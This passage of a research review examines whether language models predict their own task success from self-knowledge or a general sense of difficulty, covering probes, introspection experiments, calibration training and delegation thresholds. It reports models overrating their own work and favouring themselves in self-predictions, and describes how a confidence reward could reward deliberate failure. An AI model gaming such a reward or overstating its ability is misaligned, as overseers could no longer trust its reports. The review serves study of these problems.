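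Stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible saved between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a lost success matters. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, raised its accuracy on whether a task was feasible from 25.5 to about 90 percent. This may overstate how well it learned to judge feasibility, because even the much larger Qwen3-235B solved only 7 percent of the Sokoban puzzles, and on tasks like those a weak model can reach about the same accuracy by always answering "impossible". The model's predicted cost ranges improved less, and after training they contained the true cost at most 47 percent of the time.

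Asking the agent for an estimate can itself use many tokens. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the repair, while GPT-5.2 used under 6 percent as many. *TokenCast* (2026) forecasts the remaining tokens from what the run has used so far, with no further calls to a model.

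## Do the predictions come from self-knowledge or from a general sense of difficulty?

A model can forecast its success better than chance without knowing anything about itself. Suppose someone asks a model how likely it is to name the runner-up in a minor nineteenth-century election, and it answers 10 percent. It may have tried to recall the name and failed, which would be information about its own state. It may have recognised a kind of question that hardly anyone can answer. Or it may have learned to give a low estimate from the many accounts in its training text of earlier chatbots inventing such facts. If the model then fails to name the runner-up, the forecast looks equally good in all three cases.

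The source of a forecast matters when a model's abilities are unusual. A general sense of difficulty gives good forecasts if the model struggles with the same tasks as others, which was true of ChatGPT in the Pictionary experiment but much less true of Gemini. Knowledge of earlier AI systems helps only while the model resembles them, and new models are usually better. A model with access to its own state could forecast well even where it differs from every other model.

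It is hard to tell whether a model predicts its success from self-knowledge or from a general sense of difficulty, because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three open models of similar size. On average, two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of maths questions. One model's result on a factual question is therefore enough to predict another's about four times out of five. To test for self-knowledge, researchers check whether a model predicts its own success better than an outside source does.

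### Do the answers fit the model that gives them?

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved on nine tests and asked the same models to predict the results. They used six small or mid-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), and ran each leading model with and without reasoning. Most of the tests measure conduct, such as whether a model gives up a correct answer when a user disputes it. The test closest to task success measures accuracy in each subject of the MMLU exam.

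Each test has many conditions, such as exam subjects, and a model has a measured rate for each one. The score for a set of predictions is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the results, and 0 means they don't follow the results at all.

| Source of the prediction | All nine tests | Accuracy by exam subject |
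|---|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the test | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the exact questions, averaged | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured results, averaged | 0.53 | 0.83 |

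Models made much better predictions when they saw the exact questions, but they did about as well when asked about AI agents in general as when asked about themselves. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Other models' scores were also the best guide to which exam subjects a model was weak in.

The averages in the last two rows have an unfair advantage because averaging several answers removes some random error. For a fairer comparison, Blandfort and Pawar also scored each model's answers against its own behaviour and then against each other model's, one at a time. If the models were using self-knowledge, each model's answers should match its own behaviour best. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with the others'. On exam subjects, the figures were 0.43 and 0.40.

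Giving models their own track records did not reveal any self-knowledge either. Models that saw their measured rates on some conditions and predicted the rest scored 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same records as an outside analyst, scored 0.28. That gap could mean Sonnet 4 is better at reading records, so the researchers had six models read one another's records as well as their own. A model predicted itself from its own record no better than it predicted the other models from theirs.

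On exams, though, models mostly do well and badly on the same subjects. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 percent of the reliable variation in accuracy between subjects is specific to one model. Even perfect self-knowledge would add little to a good general sense of difficulty on this test, so the result can't show that models lack self-knowledge. Success on single tasks probably varies more from model to model. The models Barkan and colleagues tested had differing results on 59 percent of BigCodeBench tasks, although much of that is because some models are better at programming overall.

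The null result is more informative on tests where models differ. On two evaluations built from τ²-bench, a test of conversational agents, nearly all the reliable variation was specific to the model. Models' predictions about themselves were still weak (0.11 and 0.22). They did better than predictions about agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02), but other models' answers about themselves did about as well or better (0.24 and 0.21). The model saw only the opening state of each task, so part of the difficulty of predicting success was forecasting a long interaction.

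After removing what other models' behaviour could predict, Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's answers about itself still had a correlation of 0.12 with its behaviour. They caution that this small remaining correlation could come from the model reading the questions differently from the other models, rather than from self-knowledge.

### Stable answers, inverted answers and larger models

The self-descriptions were consistent but weak predictors. When the researchers split repeated answers into two halves, the halves agreed, so random variation in the replies does not explain the low scores. The smaller models' descriptions of their own accuracy by subject had a correlation of 0.38 with each other, but only 0.12 with the describing model's actual accuracy. A user who gets the same answer from one model several times, or from several models, has therefore learned little about whether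 it is true.

In another experiment, six models each predicted the exam accuracy of all six, identified by name. Their predictions scored 0.16 on average when they were about themselves and 0.15 when they were about the other models. Every other model predicted Llama 3.3's strong and weak subjects better than Llama 3.3 did.

When the models also saw the exact questions, they predicted their own accuracy better (0.41) than other models' accuracy (0.21). But a model's predictions about another model matched its own accuracy (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21). Reading a question apparently starts part of the work of answering it, which affects the prediction regardless of which model it is about. If so, the model has information about its own state but also applies it to other models. The advantage on exam subjects nearly disappeared on the held-out test data.

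Some models' answers were informative but inverted. On the test of whether a model gives in to a user who disputes a correct answer, some models rated themselves strong in the subjects where they gave in most. The researchers used part of the data to learn which models' answers were inverted, then flipped those answers. For one way of asking, this raised the score from 0.23 to 0.35. The inversion appeared only in some models and mainly on this test. Forecasts of success can also be inverted. Reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.3 gives one of 0.7, but only someone with a record of past results would know to reverse it.

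Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. On the four tests that suited the comparison, the leading models' answers from a description scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Their predictions after seeing the exact questions scored 0.36, against 0.32. Across all 12 set-ups, accuracy on the exam correlated positively but not significantly (0.48) with the quality of self-description. Where the leading models did improve, they also got better at predicting smaller models' behaviour, which suggests that they had a better idea of how AI assistants behave in general.

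### What a model's internal activity contains

A model may have information about its chances of success that it doesn't express. Kadavath and colleagues, using a value head, and Yang and colleagues, using probes, predicted success from a model's internal activity before it answered. But that activity also represents the question's topic, wording and obscurity, so a probe could be detecting only a general sense of difficulty.

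Ashuach and colleagues tested this by comparing probes trained on a model's own activity with probes trained on another model's. To predict which questions Llama will answer correctly, for example, one probe uses Llama's activity as it reads each question, and another uses Qwen's. If both probes do equally well, Llama's activity contains no information about its chances of success that Qwen's activity lacks. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths questions.

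Over all the questions, a model's own activity gave no clear advantage in predicting its success. Probes on other models did as well in maths, and on the factual sets they did as well for two of the three models. The third model's own activity predicted its success best, but it was also the best for predicting the other two models' success. The third model therefore probably just represented the questions better.

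This does not settle the matter, because if two models usually succeed and fail on the same questions, activity in Qwen that predicts whether Qwen knows an answer will usually also predict whether Llama does. So the researchers trained the probes on all the questions but scored them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On those questions, a model's own activity predicted its success better than the other model's activity did, by about 5 percent, for all three models on all three factual sets. It still had no advantage in maths.

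Selecting the questions this way makes the outside probe look worse than it would be in use. Suppose each model's activity reveals perfectly whether that model knows the answer, and nothing else, and the two models agree on 80 percent of questions. The outside probe is then right 80 percent of the time overall but wrong whenever the models disagree, while a probe on the model's own activity is always right. The comparison is very sensitive to private information, so the 5 percent advantage looks small and the lack of any advantage in maths is more convincing.

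The factual advantage appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew in later ones. Ashuach and colleagues think this reflects the model retrieving a fact from memory as it reads. Success on a calculation may depend mostly on the working, which has not begun when the model finishes reading the question. If so, forecasts for programming tasks should resemble those for maths, but Ashuach and colleagues did not test code. They repeated the work with a 32-billion-parameter model and found the same overall pattern.

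Probes did much worse on questions where models disagreed than on the full sets. Ashuach and colleagues attribute this to such questions lying at a boundary where models are less certain. That is plausible for some of these questions, but one model may reliably know a fact that another reliably does not, and then the question is on neither model's capability frontier.

### What a model can use when it judges itself

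A model may be unable to use information found in its activity to predict its own success. Agolli distinguishes between information that a system *contains*, which someone examining its internal states could recover; information that it *uses* to decide which conclusions to keep; and information *available* to its self-assessment, which shapes its judgements of its own work.

In support, Agolli cites Orgad and colleagues (2025), who compared two ways of detecting a model's wrong answers to a set of factual questions. A classifier using the model's activity at the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.85, while asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.74. Agolli also cites Kumaran and colleagues (2025), who found that the probability a model gives to the words of its answer predicts whether it will change that answer when given contrary advice. Below a certain level of confidence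 the models were easily swayed, and above it they resisted. So some of this information affects what a model does, whether or not the model can report it.

An invented example in Agolli's paper shows what can go wrong when the self-assessment lacks such information. An agent reaches 1,000 conclusions that a reliable reviewer then questions, and only 100 of them rest on sound reasoning. The agent decides which to keep using an internal signal that is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and 45 of the 900 unsound ones. Its self-assessment has no access to this signal and relies on a separate check. The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions overall, but it is wrong in most of the cases where it disagrees with the agent's decision. For example, it rejects 101 conclusions that the agent keeps, and 57 of those are sound.

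Agolli acknowledges that the evidence does not establish this split in any current system. The experiments measured whether answers were correct, but the argument depends on whether the reasoning was sound, and a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. No study has yet measured an internal signal of soundness.

Comparing a probe with a direct question also favors the probe. A probe learns from hundreds or thousands of the model's past answers, each labelled right or wrong, while the model usually gets no such record before someone asks for its confidence. When a probe beats a model's stated forecasts, as Yang and colleagues' probe did for Qwen3-8B on obscure factual questions, part of the gap could come from the labels, which teach the probe how rarely the model succeeds on such questions. Ashuach and colleagues' comparison between two probes with the same labels is therefore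 better evidence of private information than a comparison between a probe and a model's stated confidence.

Other researchers have directly tested whether models have access to their internal states, by planting a concept in a model's activity and asking whether it notices anything. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the most capable models succeeded on about 20 percent of trials under the best conditions. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of further experiments of this kind, reproduced them on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent access, though the strongest candidates for having it are models that outsiders cannot examine directly.

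In contrast, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, describes recent leading models that can assess their confidence in their own knowledge and make decisions based on it. This ability differed between factual and reasoning questions and between multiple-choice and short-answer formats. However, a model could make good decisions from confidence that reflects only how hard a question is for models in general. Barkan and colleagues' contractors followed their stated probabilities closely, but that did not show where the probabilities came from.

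### A memory of what earlier systems could do

A language model learns about AI from text written before its own release, and that text describes older and usually weaker systems. If the model judges its own ability by those descriptions, it will underestimate what it can do.

Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI which AI model they thought they were. The models were not given a system prompt, the instructions that normally precede a conversation and often include the model's name. They identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their size within the family or their version. The work is a blog post that Variengien labels "quick experimental results", so the finding still needs to be confirmed.

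The models were also poor at estimating their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Recent models' estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores, although Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models. If a large and a small model give about the same estimate, it can't depend much on what each of them can do.

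Variengien then gave the models web access and coding tools so that they could test themselves, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the change came when a model found its knowledge cutoff date and inferred that it was released later. This is a sensible inference about AI systems in general, but it doesn't use anything the model observed itself doing. Variengien suggests that outside evidence, such as descriptions of earlier models, may shape these self-descriptions more than the millions of hard tasks the models solved in training.

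The small revisions might not be a failure, though. Solving a hard problem is weak evidence of a model's position on an index without information about which other models can solve it. A model that writes its own test may also choose problems it can already check, which would tend to be ones it can solve. A fairer experiment would give each model its own results and those of several named models on a standard set of questions, then test whether its estimate moved as far as the evidence justified.

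### Underestimating ability and overestimating success

Variengien's result appears to contradict the coding experiments, in which Barkan and colleagues found every model overconfident. Barkan and colleagues tested different models that were at least a year older. But both results could hold even for the same model, because a forecast of success depends on the task's difficulty as well as the model's ability.

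A formula used in exam scoring puts ability and difficulty on one scale and gives the chance of success as 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)), which is 50 percent when the two are equal. Suppose a model with an ability of 3 attempts a software repair with a difficulty of 4, so its chance of success is 27 percent. The model estimates its ability at only 2, because it bases the estimate on an older system. It also rates the repair as routine, with a difficulty of 1, because the issue report does not mention the other files that need changing. It therefore predicts a 73 percent chance of success, which is 46 points too high, because it underestimated the difficulty by three units and its ability by only one.

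Software repair benchmarks seem likely to produce this kind of error because a hidden test may require behaviour that the task description barely mentions, and a model can't account for a requirement it has missed. Maths and exam questions usually state everything that matters, so there is less to miss. This fits the results from *LADDER*, in which the most accurate models underestimated how well they would do on exam questions.

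A model's prediction also depends on whether it is asked about a set of questions or a single answer. In Xu and colleagues' test on obscure factual questions, GPT-4o underestimated how many it would get right, then overrated its individual answers. The first kind of prediction is probably based on general beliefs about what AI systems can do, and the second on how convincing the answer looks. Asking a model to place itself on a capability index is an extreme case of the first kind.

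### Is overconfidence about the self at all?

Overconfidence on coding tasks might also reflect a general tendency to overestimate success, regardless of who does the work. Kaddour and colleagues' results partly support this, because GPT and Gemini overrated each other's patches as well as their own, and Gemini rated GPT's patches even more generously than its own.

In LifeEval, which tests models on guessing people's age at death, models were underconfident on the easiest questions. A uniform upward bias in confidence does not fit that result. Confidence that responds too little to difficulty would explain it, and would also make models overconfident on hard tasks, as a uniform bias would.

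Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict results for "you" and for AI agents in general. On six tests where a high rate is bad, such as those on lying or misuse, models predicted a rate 15 points lower for themselves when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, naming the model raised the prediction. So models shift their answers in their own favour. Even so, their predictions of their exam accuracy were about 7 points too low on average, and other models' self-descriptions were too low by nearly the same amount.

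An experiment on hard software tasks could separate these causes by asking the same model to estimate the chance that it will solve a task, the chance that a named agent with a similar success rate will solve it, and the chance of an unrelated event whose frequency is known. If all three estimates are too high, the model overestimates probabilities in general. If only the software estimates are too high, it underestimates the difficulty of the tasks, and any further overestimate of its own chance reflects overconfidence in its own ability. The comparison works only if the unrelated events include both low and high frequencies, since a model whose estimates stay near the middle would otherwise seem to overestimate or underestimate depending on which events the experimenter chose.

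## Can training make a model a better judge of its own ability?

Training can make a model a much better judge of its own ability, but most of the measured improvement comes from learning its overall success rate and distinguishing easy tasks from hopeless ones. Only one of the four main experiments here shows how a trained model's forecasts vary with its true chance of success. In that experiment, the forecasts are least accurate on questions the model almost never gets right, not on questions at the limit of its ability.

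The basic method is to run a model on many tasks, record which attempts succeed, and train it to state probabilities that match its success rate. Kadavath and colleagues' value head was an early version. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reinforcement learning aimed at confidence the leading approach. The paper's method adds rewards for accurate confidence scores to the training that already rewards right answers, so it needs no separate stage.

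### What the reward teaches

Suppose a model states a probability c and receives a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the success chance is p, the average reward is

1 − (c − p)² − p(1 − p).

This is one minus the expected Brier score, so it is highest when c equals p. Single outcomes are enough to push c towards p, so nobody needs to know p.

A model that cannot tell which tasks it will succeed on earns the most reward by stating its average success rate on every task. An overconfident model can therefore gain more from learning that average than from learning to tell tasks apart. If it states 75 percent on every task but succeeds on only 20 percent of them, switching to 20 percent raises its average reward by 0.30, and telling the tasks apart can add at most another 0.16. A large fall in calibration error after training may therefore mean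 only that the model has learned its average success rate. Correcting its forecasts against past results could have achieved the same fall without training.

### The target moves

Training a model to judge its ability usually changes the same parameters that it uses to solve tasks, so the ability can change too.

Rewarding a model for accurate forecasts can also reward it for failing. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the squared error of the forecast. A model that forecasts its chance of success, p, exactly then loses p(1 − p) on average, which is zero when it always fails as well as when it always succeeds. If training also affects how the model attempts the task, it could earn the full reward by failing every time and forecasting failure. Adding one point for success fixes this, because the average total for an exact forecaster becomes 1 + p², which never falls as p rises. The fix can fail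 if the forecast is weighted too heavily. If the forecast counted twice as much as success, a model with a 25 percent chance of success would earn 1.875 on average with exact forecasts, and 2 if it always failed and forecast failure.

One remedy is to update the confidence target as the model changes. In *CALIBER* (2026), the model states one probability before it reasons and another after it answers. Training moves the first towards the current model's success rate over several sampled attempts at the same prompt. Another remedy is to delay confidence training until the model's ability has settled. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training a model first to answer correctly and then to state its confidence.

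### Supervised examples and rewards

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's ability changes as it is trained to judge that ability. Before answering a question, a model had to choose between solving it and handing it to a stronger system. To label the training questions, they ran each model on them five times before training. They counted a maths problem as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

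The researchers trained six open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the right decision, with or without written reasons. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own reasons and decision, then gains a point if the decision matches the label and loses one if it does not. After training, they ran each model five times on the test questions and scored its decisions against what it could now do.

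Supervised training on the decision alone destroyed much of the ability that the models were learning to judge. On average, they kept 34 percent of their original accuracy in maths and 20 percent in science. Adding written reasons raised this to between 83 and 91 percent, and reinforcement learning preserved about 100 percent. In one science run, the supervised model's accuracy collapsed while its decisions increasingly matched the original labels, which reflected its ability before training, so the decisions became less accurate about its current ability.

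The researchers then tried gentler forms of supervised training. The table gives results in maths for two models, averaged over three runs. The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two decisions. Each F1 score combines the share of those decisions that were right with the share of problems calling for that decision on which the model made it. A perfect judge scores 1, and random decisions for Qwen3-4B scored 0.47.

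| Training | Qwen3-1.7B: score | Accuracy kept | Qwen3-4B: score | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 100% | 0.51 | 100% |
| Supervised, tuned learning rate | 0.64 | 72% | 0.67 | 97% |
| Supervised, changing only a small add-on (LoRA) | 0.73 | 99% | 0.62 | 100% |
| Supervised, mixed with practice at solving | 0.63 | 95% | 0.75 | 100% |
| Probe on the unchanged model | 0.70 | 100% | 0.71 | 100% |
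| Reinforcement learning | 0.84 | 100% | 0.85 | 103% |

Protecting the ability therefore does not close the gap. In the paper's main comparison, reinforcement learning scored 0.80 for both models, so results can shift by a few hundredths between set-ups. Reinforcement learning's lead was also smaller in science, where supervised training on written reasons worked better for Qwen3-14B (0.61 against 0.57).

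A model can choose to solve about as many problems as it is able to and still choose the wrong ones. In maths, Qwen3-4B trained on reasons written by a stronger model chose to solve 82.4 percent of problems and could solve 81.8 percent. Yet only 79.0 percent of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had chosen to solve every problem. After reinforcement learning, 87.8 percent were right.

Reinforcement learning was difficult because the untrained Qwen models chose to solve nearly every question. The method compares 16 responses to the same question, and if all 16 make the same decision, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing. The researchers therefore began training with questions on which the decisions varied. Without this stage, Qwen3-8B chose to solve 484 of the 490 test problems. The model could not solve 62 to 70 percent of these starting questions, compared with 20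 to 34 percent of the full set. The paper calls them boundary cases, but they were selected because the model's decision varied, and its success on them may not vary.

### Transfer to new subjects

A model that has only memorised which maths problems it can solve should be bad at judging its ability in other subjects. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues tested the trained models on subjects they had not trained on. Models trained on science scored 0.79 and 0.78 in maths, nearly as well as models trained on maths. Models trained on maths scored only 0.63 and 0.51 in science.

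The models were also tested on 722 Python problems. Before training, the two smallest Qwen models handed over at most two of them. After training on maths alone, Qwen3-1.7B handed over about 124. It could solve 15 percent of these on a single attempt, compared with 67 percent of those it kept. Its score rose from 0.36 to 0.64. The score of Qwen3-4B, which was trained on science, rose from 0.41 to 0.63.

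To check whether the decisions reflected the models' own ability or how hard the problems were in general, the researchers had an unrelated model, OLMoE, attempt every Python problem 32 times. After adjusting for OLMoE's pass rate, the decisions still correlated at 0.22 to 0.32 with the deciding model's own pass rate. After adjusting for the deciding model's pass rate instead, their correlation with OLMoE's was below 0.1. A rule that handed over the problems OLMoE solved least often also did about 0.05 worse than the trained models. This is better evidence of model-specific knowledge than most untrained models provide. But OLMoE was the only comparison model, and one more like Qwen might have predicted Qwen's results nearly as well.

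### Which problems produced the gain

The maths test mixed 300 school problems, 100 competition problems and 90 from AIME, a much harder competition, so a model could score well by recognising the type of problem. To measure this effect, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions within each source. This kept the number of problems the model handed over from each source but removed any link between its decisions and individual problems. Qwen3-4B scored 0.80 with its real decisions and 0.70 with the shuffled ones. Since random decisions scored 0.47, about 70 percent of its advantage over chance could come from telling the sources apart. The remaining 0.10 reflects discrimination between problems from the same source, but some of that may come from separating easy problems from hopeless ones, since each source contains both.

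The labels also obscure which problems are at the limit of the model's ability. If one right answer in five makes a problem solvable, a problem with an even chance of success gets that label 97 percent of the time, almost as often as one the model always solves. The label is equally likely to be given or withheld when the chance of success is about 13 percent. The maths scores are therefore almost no evidence of whether the model can recognise an even chance. Requiring three right answers moves the point of greatest uncertainty to 50 percent, and the science scores, which use that rule, were lower (0.57 to 0.69 after reinforcement learning, against 0.75 to 0.89 in maths). The model might be worse at judging its chances on problems at its limit, but the subject and the question format changed too.

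The Python data could answer this question, because the researchers ran the original and the trained models 32 times on each problem. They could sort the problems by pass rate and see how often the model chose to solve the ones with intermediate rates.

### Keeping the solver unchanged

Another way to keep the model's ability fixed during this training is to train the predictor separately from the solver. *IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) adds a special token after the prompt and trains a small set of extra weights that act only on that token. The token can use everything the model has computed about the prompt, and a small classifier turns the token's output into a probability of success. The software leaves the token out of the memory used to write the reply, so the model's normal output does not change.

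With Qwen3-8B, this reached an AUROC of 0.90 on question answering, 14 points above DeBERTa, a text classifier. Part of the lead may come from Qwen understanding text better and from DeBERTa's 512-token limit, which is too short for some prompts. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the judge uses knowledge of itself.

The 0.90 also doesn't show how well the model judges frontier questions. One of the test sets combines school maths with two sets of exam questions, one built to be harder than the other. Suppose a model has a 95 percent chance of success on every question in one half of a test and a 50 percent chance on every question in the other. A judge that could only tell which half a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.78, without distinguishing any two questions in the same half.

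### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what models learn from such training. They trained ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, without reasoning. Because the questions were multiple-choice, the researchers could read a model's exact chance of success from the probability it assigned to the correct option, without repeated attempts. Training left the adapted copy of each model unable to answer questions, so the copy always predicted the accuracy of the unchanged original.

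Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.73 on topics held out of training. On arithmetic, where the held-out questions closely resembled the training ones, confidence tracked accuracy almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99 for Qwen3.5-9B. On held-out medical topics, that model's confidence correlated less with its accuracy (0.81) than with its *output consistency* (0.94), which measures how much its answers concentrate on one option. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence also switched to tracking consistency.

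Consistency is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly across the options. The table shows the consistency, calculated with the paper's formula, for four invented questions with four options each.

| Probability on the right option | Probabilities on the wrong options | Success chance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 3% each | 90% | 0.69 |
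| 3% | 90%, 3%, 3% | 3% | 0.69 |
| 50% | About 17% each | 50% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 0.50 |

The model answers the questions in the first two rows with the same consistency, although it nearly always gets one right and the other wrong. Consistency predicts success well only if the answers a model gives consistently are usually right. If a model has learned a falsehood as firmly as a fact, the spread of its answers won't reveal the error.

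Yax and colleagues plotted the trained forecasts against the true success chance, which the other three papers do not do. For most models on the science and medical questions, the plot was U-shaped. In the example they describe in detail, Qwen3.5-9B on medicine, the forecasts were accurate on questions the model nearly always got right and slightly too low at intermediate success chances. They were far too high on many questions with a success chance near zero, where the model kept choosing the same wrong answer. The forecasts also never fell below 25 percent, the success rate from guessing, although the true chance often did. So the errors did not peak at the frontier, which matches the pattern in untrained models. But multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning are very different from software repairs, and the models were all small.

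The consistency signal also emerged early in training, while accuracy on the training questions came later and did not carry over to distant topics. Yax and colleagues compare the first signal to knowing one's own state and the second to an observer learning someone's record. On this account, a model can learn to expect its confident errors only from results on similar questions.

They also suggest that perfect self-knowledge may be impossible, because a finite system would have to store a full description of its limits alongside its knowledge. The argument is informal and proves little, since a description of a limit can be short. For example, "fails at multiplying seven-digit numbers" covers trillions of problems.

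### Training an agent on the final outcome

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* applies the reward at every step of a long task. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B worked on simulated household chores (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and simulated online shopping (WebShop). After each action, it stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed, and training scored each forecast against the final result.

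Training first on recorded attempts raised AUROC over all steps from near 0.5 to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85 in the three environments. These figures overstate how well the agent predicts its own success. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a late step probably belongs to a failure. A predictor using only the step number and output length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After a correction for both, the trained agent's AUROC was still 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to 0.5.

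The next experiment trained the agent on its own live attempts, six per task, with a reward that gave equal weight to success and to the forecast. In the household environment, four versions of the reward cut the calibration error from 42 points to between 5 and 12. But the mean forecast also fell, from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent, and only 6 percent of steps belonged to successful attempts. Most of the improvement therefore came from the agent learning to give lower forecasts in general. Its success rate stayed at about 20 percent.

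Training was useful because it made the forecasts informative earlier. In a separate check at temperature 0, the untrained agent stated exactly 50 percent at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, AUROC at the first step, before the environment had given any feedback, was between 0.64 and 0.70. Training raised AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10 percent of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49 percent to between 56 and 66 percent.

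The agent did not get better at choosing which tasks to attempt. If it had attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, it would have succeeded on about 36 percent of them before training and no higher a share after it. The training seems to have let the agent reach, at the start of an attempt, a ranking that it already reached after some feedback.

The closest tasks in this experiment to frontier tasks were those with both successes and failures, and each version of the agent had only 15 to 20 of them. On those tasks, early forecasts separated successful attempts from failed ones about as weakly after training as before, with an AUROC of roughly 0.6. Text adventure games were a partial exception, where AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but not over the whole attempt. All attempts at a task start from the same situation,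 so the first-step gain must come from the agent judging its own first action. This result also rests on few tasks, and the agent's success rate in that environment rose from 15 to 26 percent during training.

These comparisons are between attempts at the same task, so they don't show whether the agent's first forecast is close to its chance of success on a task it solves half the time. A researcher could check that by comparing the agent's average first-step forecast on each mixed task with its pass rate over many more than six attempts.

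## When can an AI's claim that it can do a task be relied on?

Whether to rely on an AI's claim that it can do a task depends on the stakes as well as the claim's accuracy. Suppose success brings a gain G and failure a loss L, both compared with not giving the model the task. If the probability of success is p, delegating the task brings pG − (1 − p)L on average, so it is worthwhile when p is above L / (G + L). The same rule applies to accepting finished work without checking it, with p as the probability that the work is correct.

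### A stated 73 percent and an actual 35

In an experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, a fresh copy of GPT-5.2-Codex gave the model's finished software repairs an average 73 percent chance of being correct, but only 35 percent were. If a correct repair gains one unit and a wrong one loses one, a repair is worth accepting when its chance of being correct is above 50 percent. Someone who relied on the 73 percent estimate would accept all 100 repairs, gaining 35 units and losing 65, an average loss of 0.30 per repair. As with Barkan and colleagues' contractors, this would be a reasonable choice based on a wrong estimate.

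With enough past results, the user could correct the forecasts so that they averaged 35 percent. But the original forecasts hardly separated correct repairs from wrong ones (AUROC 0.58), so nearly all the corrected forecasts would be close to 35 percent and below the threshold. The user would then decline almost every repair and earn about zero, which is 0.30 better than accepting everything but no better than not using the agent.

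The user can earn more only if the forecasts are higher for correct repairs than for wrong ones more often. The table shows what the user would earn at several levels of AUROC, assuming that the forecasts for correct and wrong repairs follow normal curves of equal width and that the user corrects the forecasts before applying the threshold.

| AUROC | Repairs accepted, out of 100 | Share of accepted repairs that are correct | Average earnings per repair |
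|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 1 | 53% | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | 19 | 60% | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 27 | 68% | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 32 | 78% | 0.18 |
| 1.00 | 35 | 100% | 0.35 |

Kaddour and colleagues' best single forecast for this model before the attempt had an AUROC of 0.62, which would yield about 0.01 per repair.

### The stakes set the threshold

The chance of success at which it becomes worth giving a task to an AI can be far from 50 percent. Suppose a developer asks for a draft that would save 40 minutes if it is good and take 5 minutes to read and discard if it is not. The threshold is 5/45, or about 11 percent. For a database change that would save an hour if it works and take 19 hours to recover from if it doesn't, the threshold is 19/20, or 95 percent.

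An agent that succeeds 35 percent of the time should get all of the drafts and none of the database changes. A user who believed its success rate was 73 percent would make the same decisions, since both rates are above the 11 percent threshold for drafts and below the 95 percent threshold for database changes. The inflated figure causes a wrong decision only when the threshold lies between 35 and 73 percent, which means that the harm from a failure is between about half and 2.7 times the benefit of a success.

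A user can safely act on a model's claim that it can do a task when the model's overall success rate on that kind of task is far above the rate at which delegating becomes worthwhile, because the user would delegate even without the claim. If the model solves 95 percent of such tasks, and each success gains the user one point and each failure loses one, delegating every task gains an average of 0.90 points per task. A user who could foresee every failure and not delegate those tasks would average 0.95, so even a perfect forecast would add only 0.05.

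A user depends most on the claim when the success chance is close to the threshold, since a small error in the forecast can then reverse the decision. But these mistakes lose little on average, because the average result of delegating is (G + L) times the difference between the success chance and the threshold. With equal stakes of one unit, wrongly delegating a task with a 45 percent chance loses 0.10 on average, while wrongly delegating one with a 10 percent chance loses 0.80. So a model does much more harm by rating nearly hopeless tasks at 60 percent than by being a few points off near the threshold. The studies of difficulty found that models tend to overrate nearly hopeless tasks.

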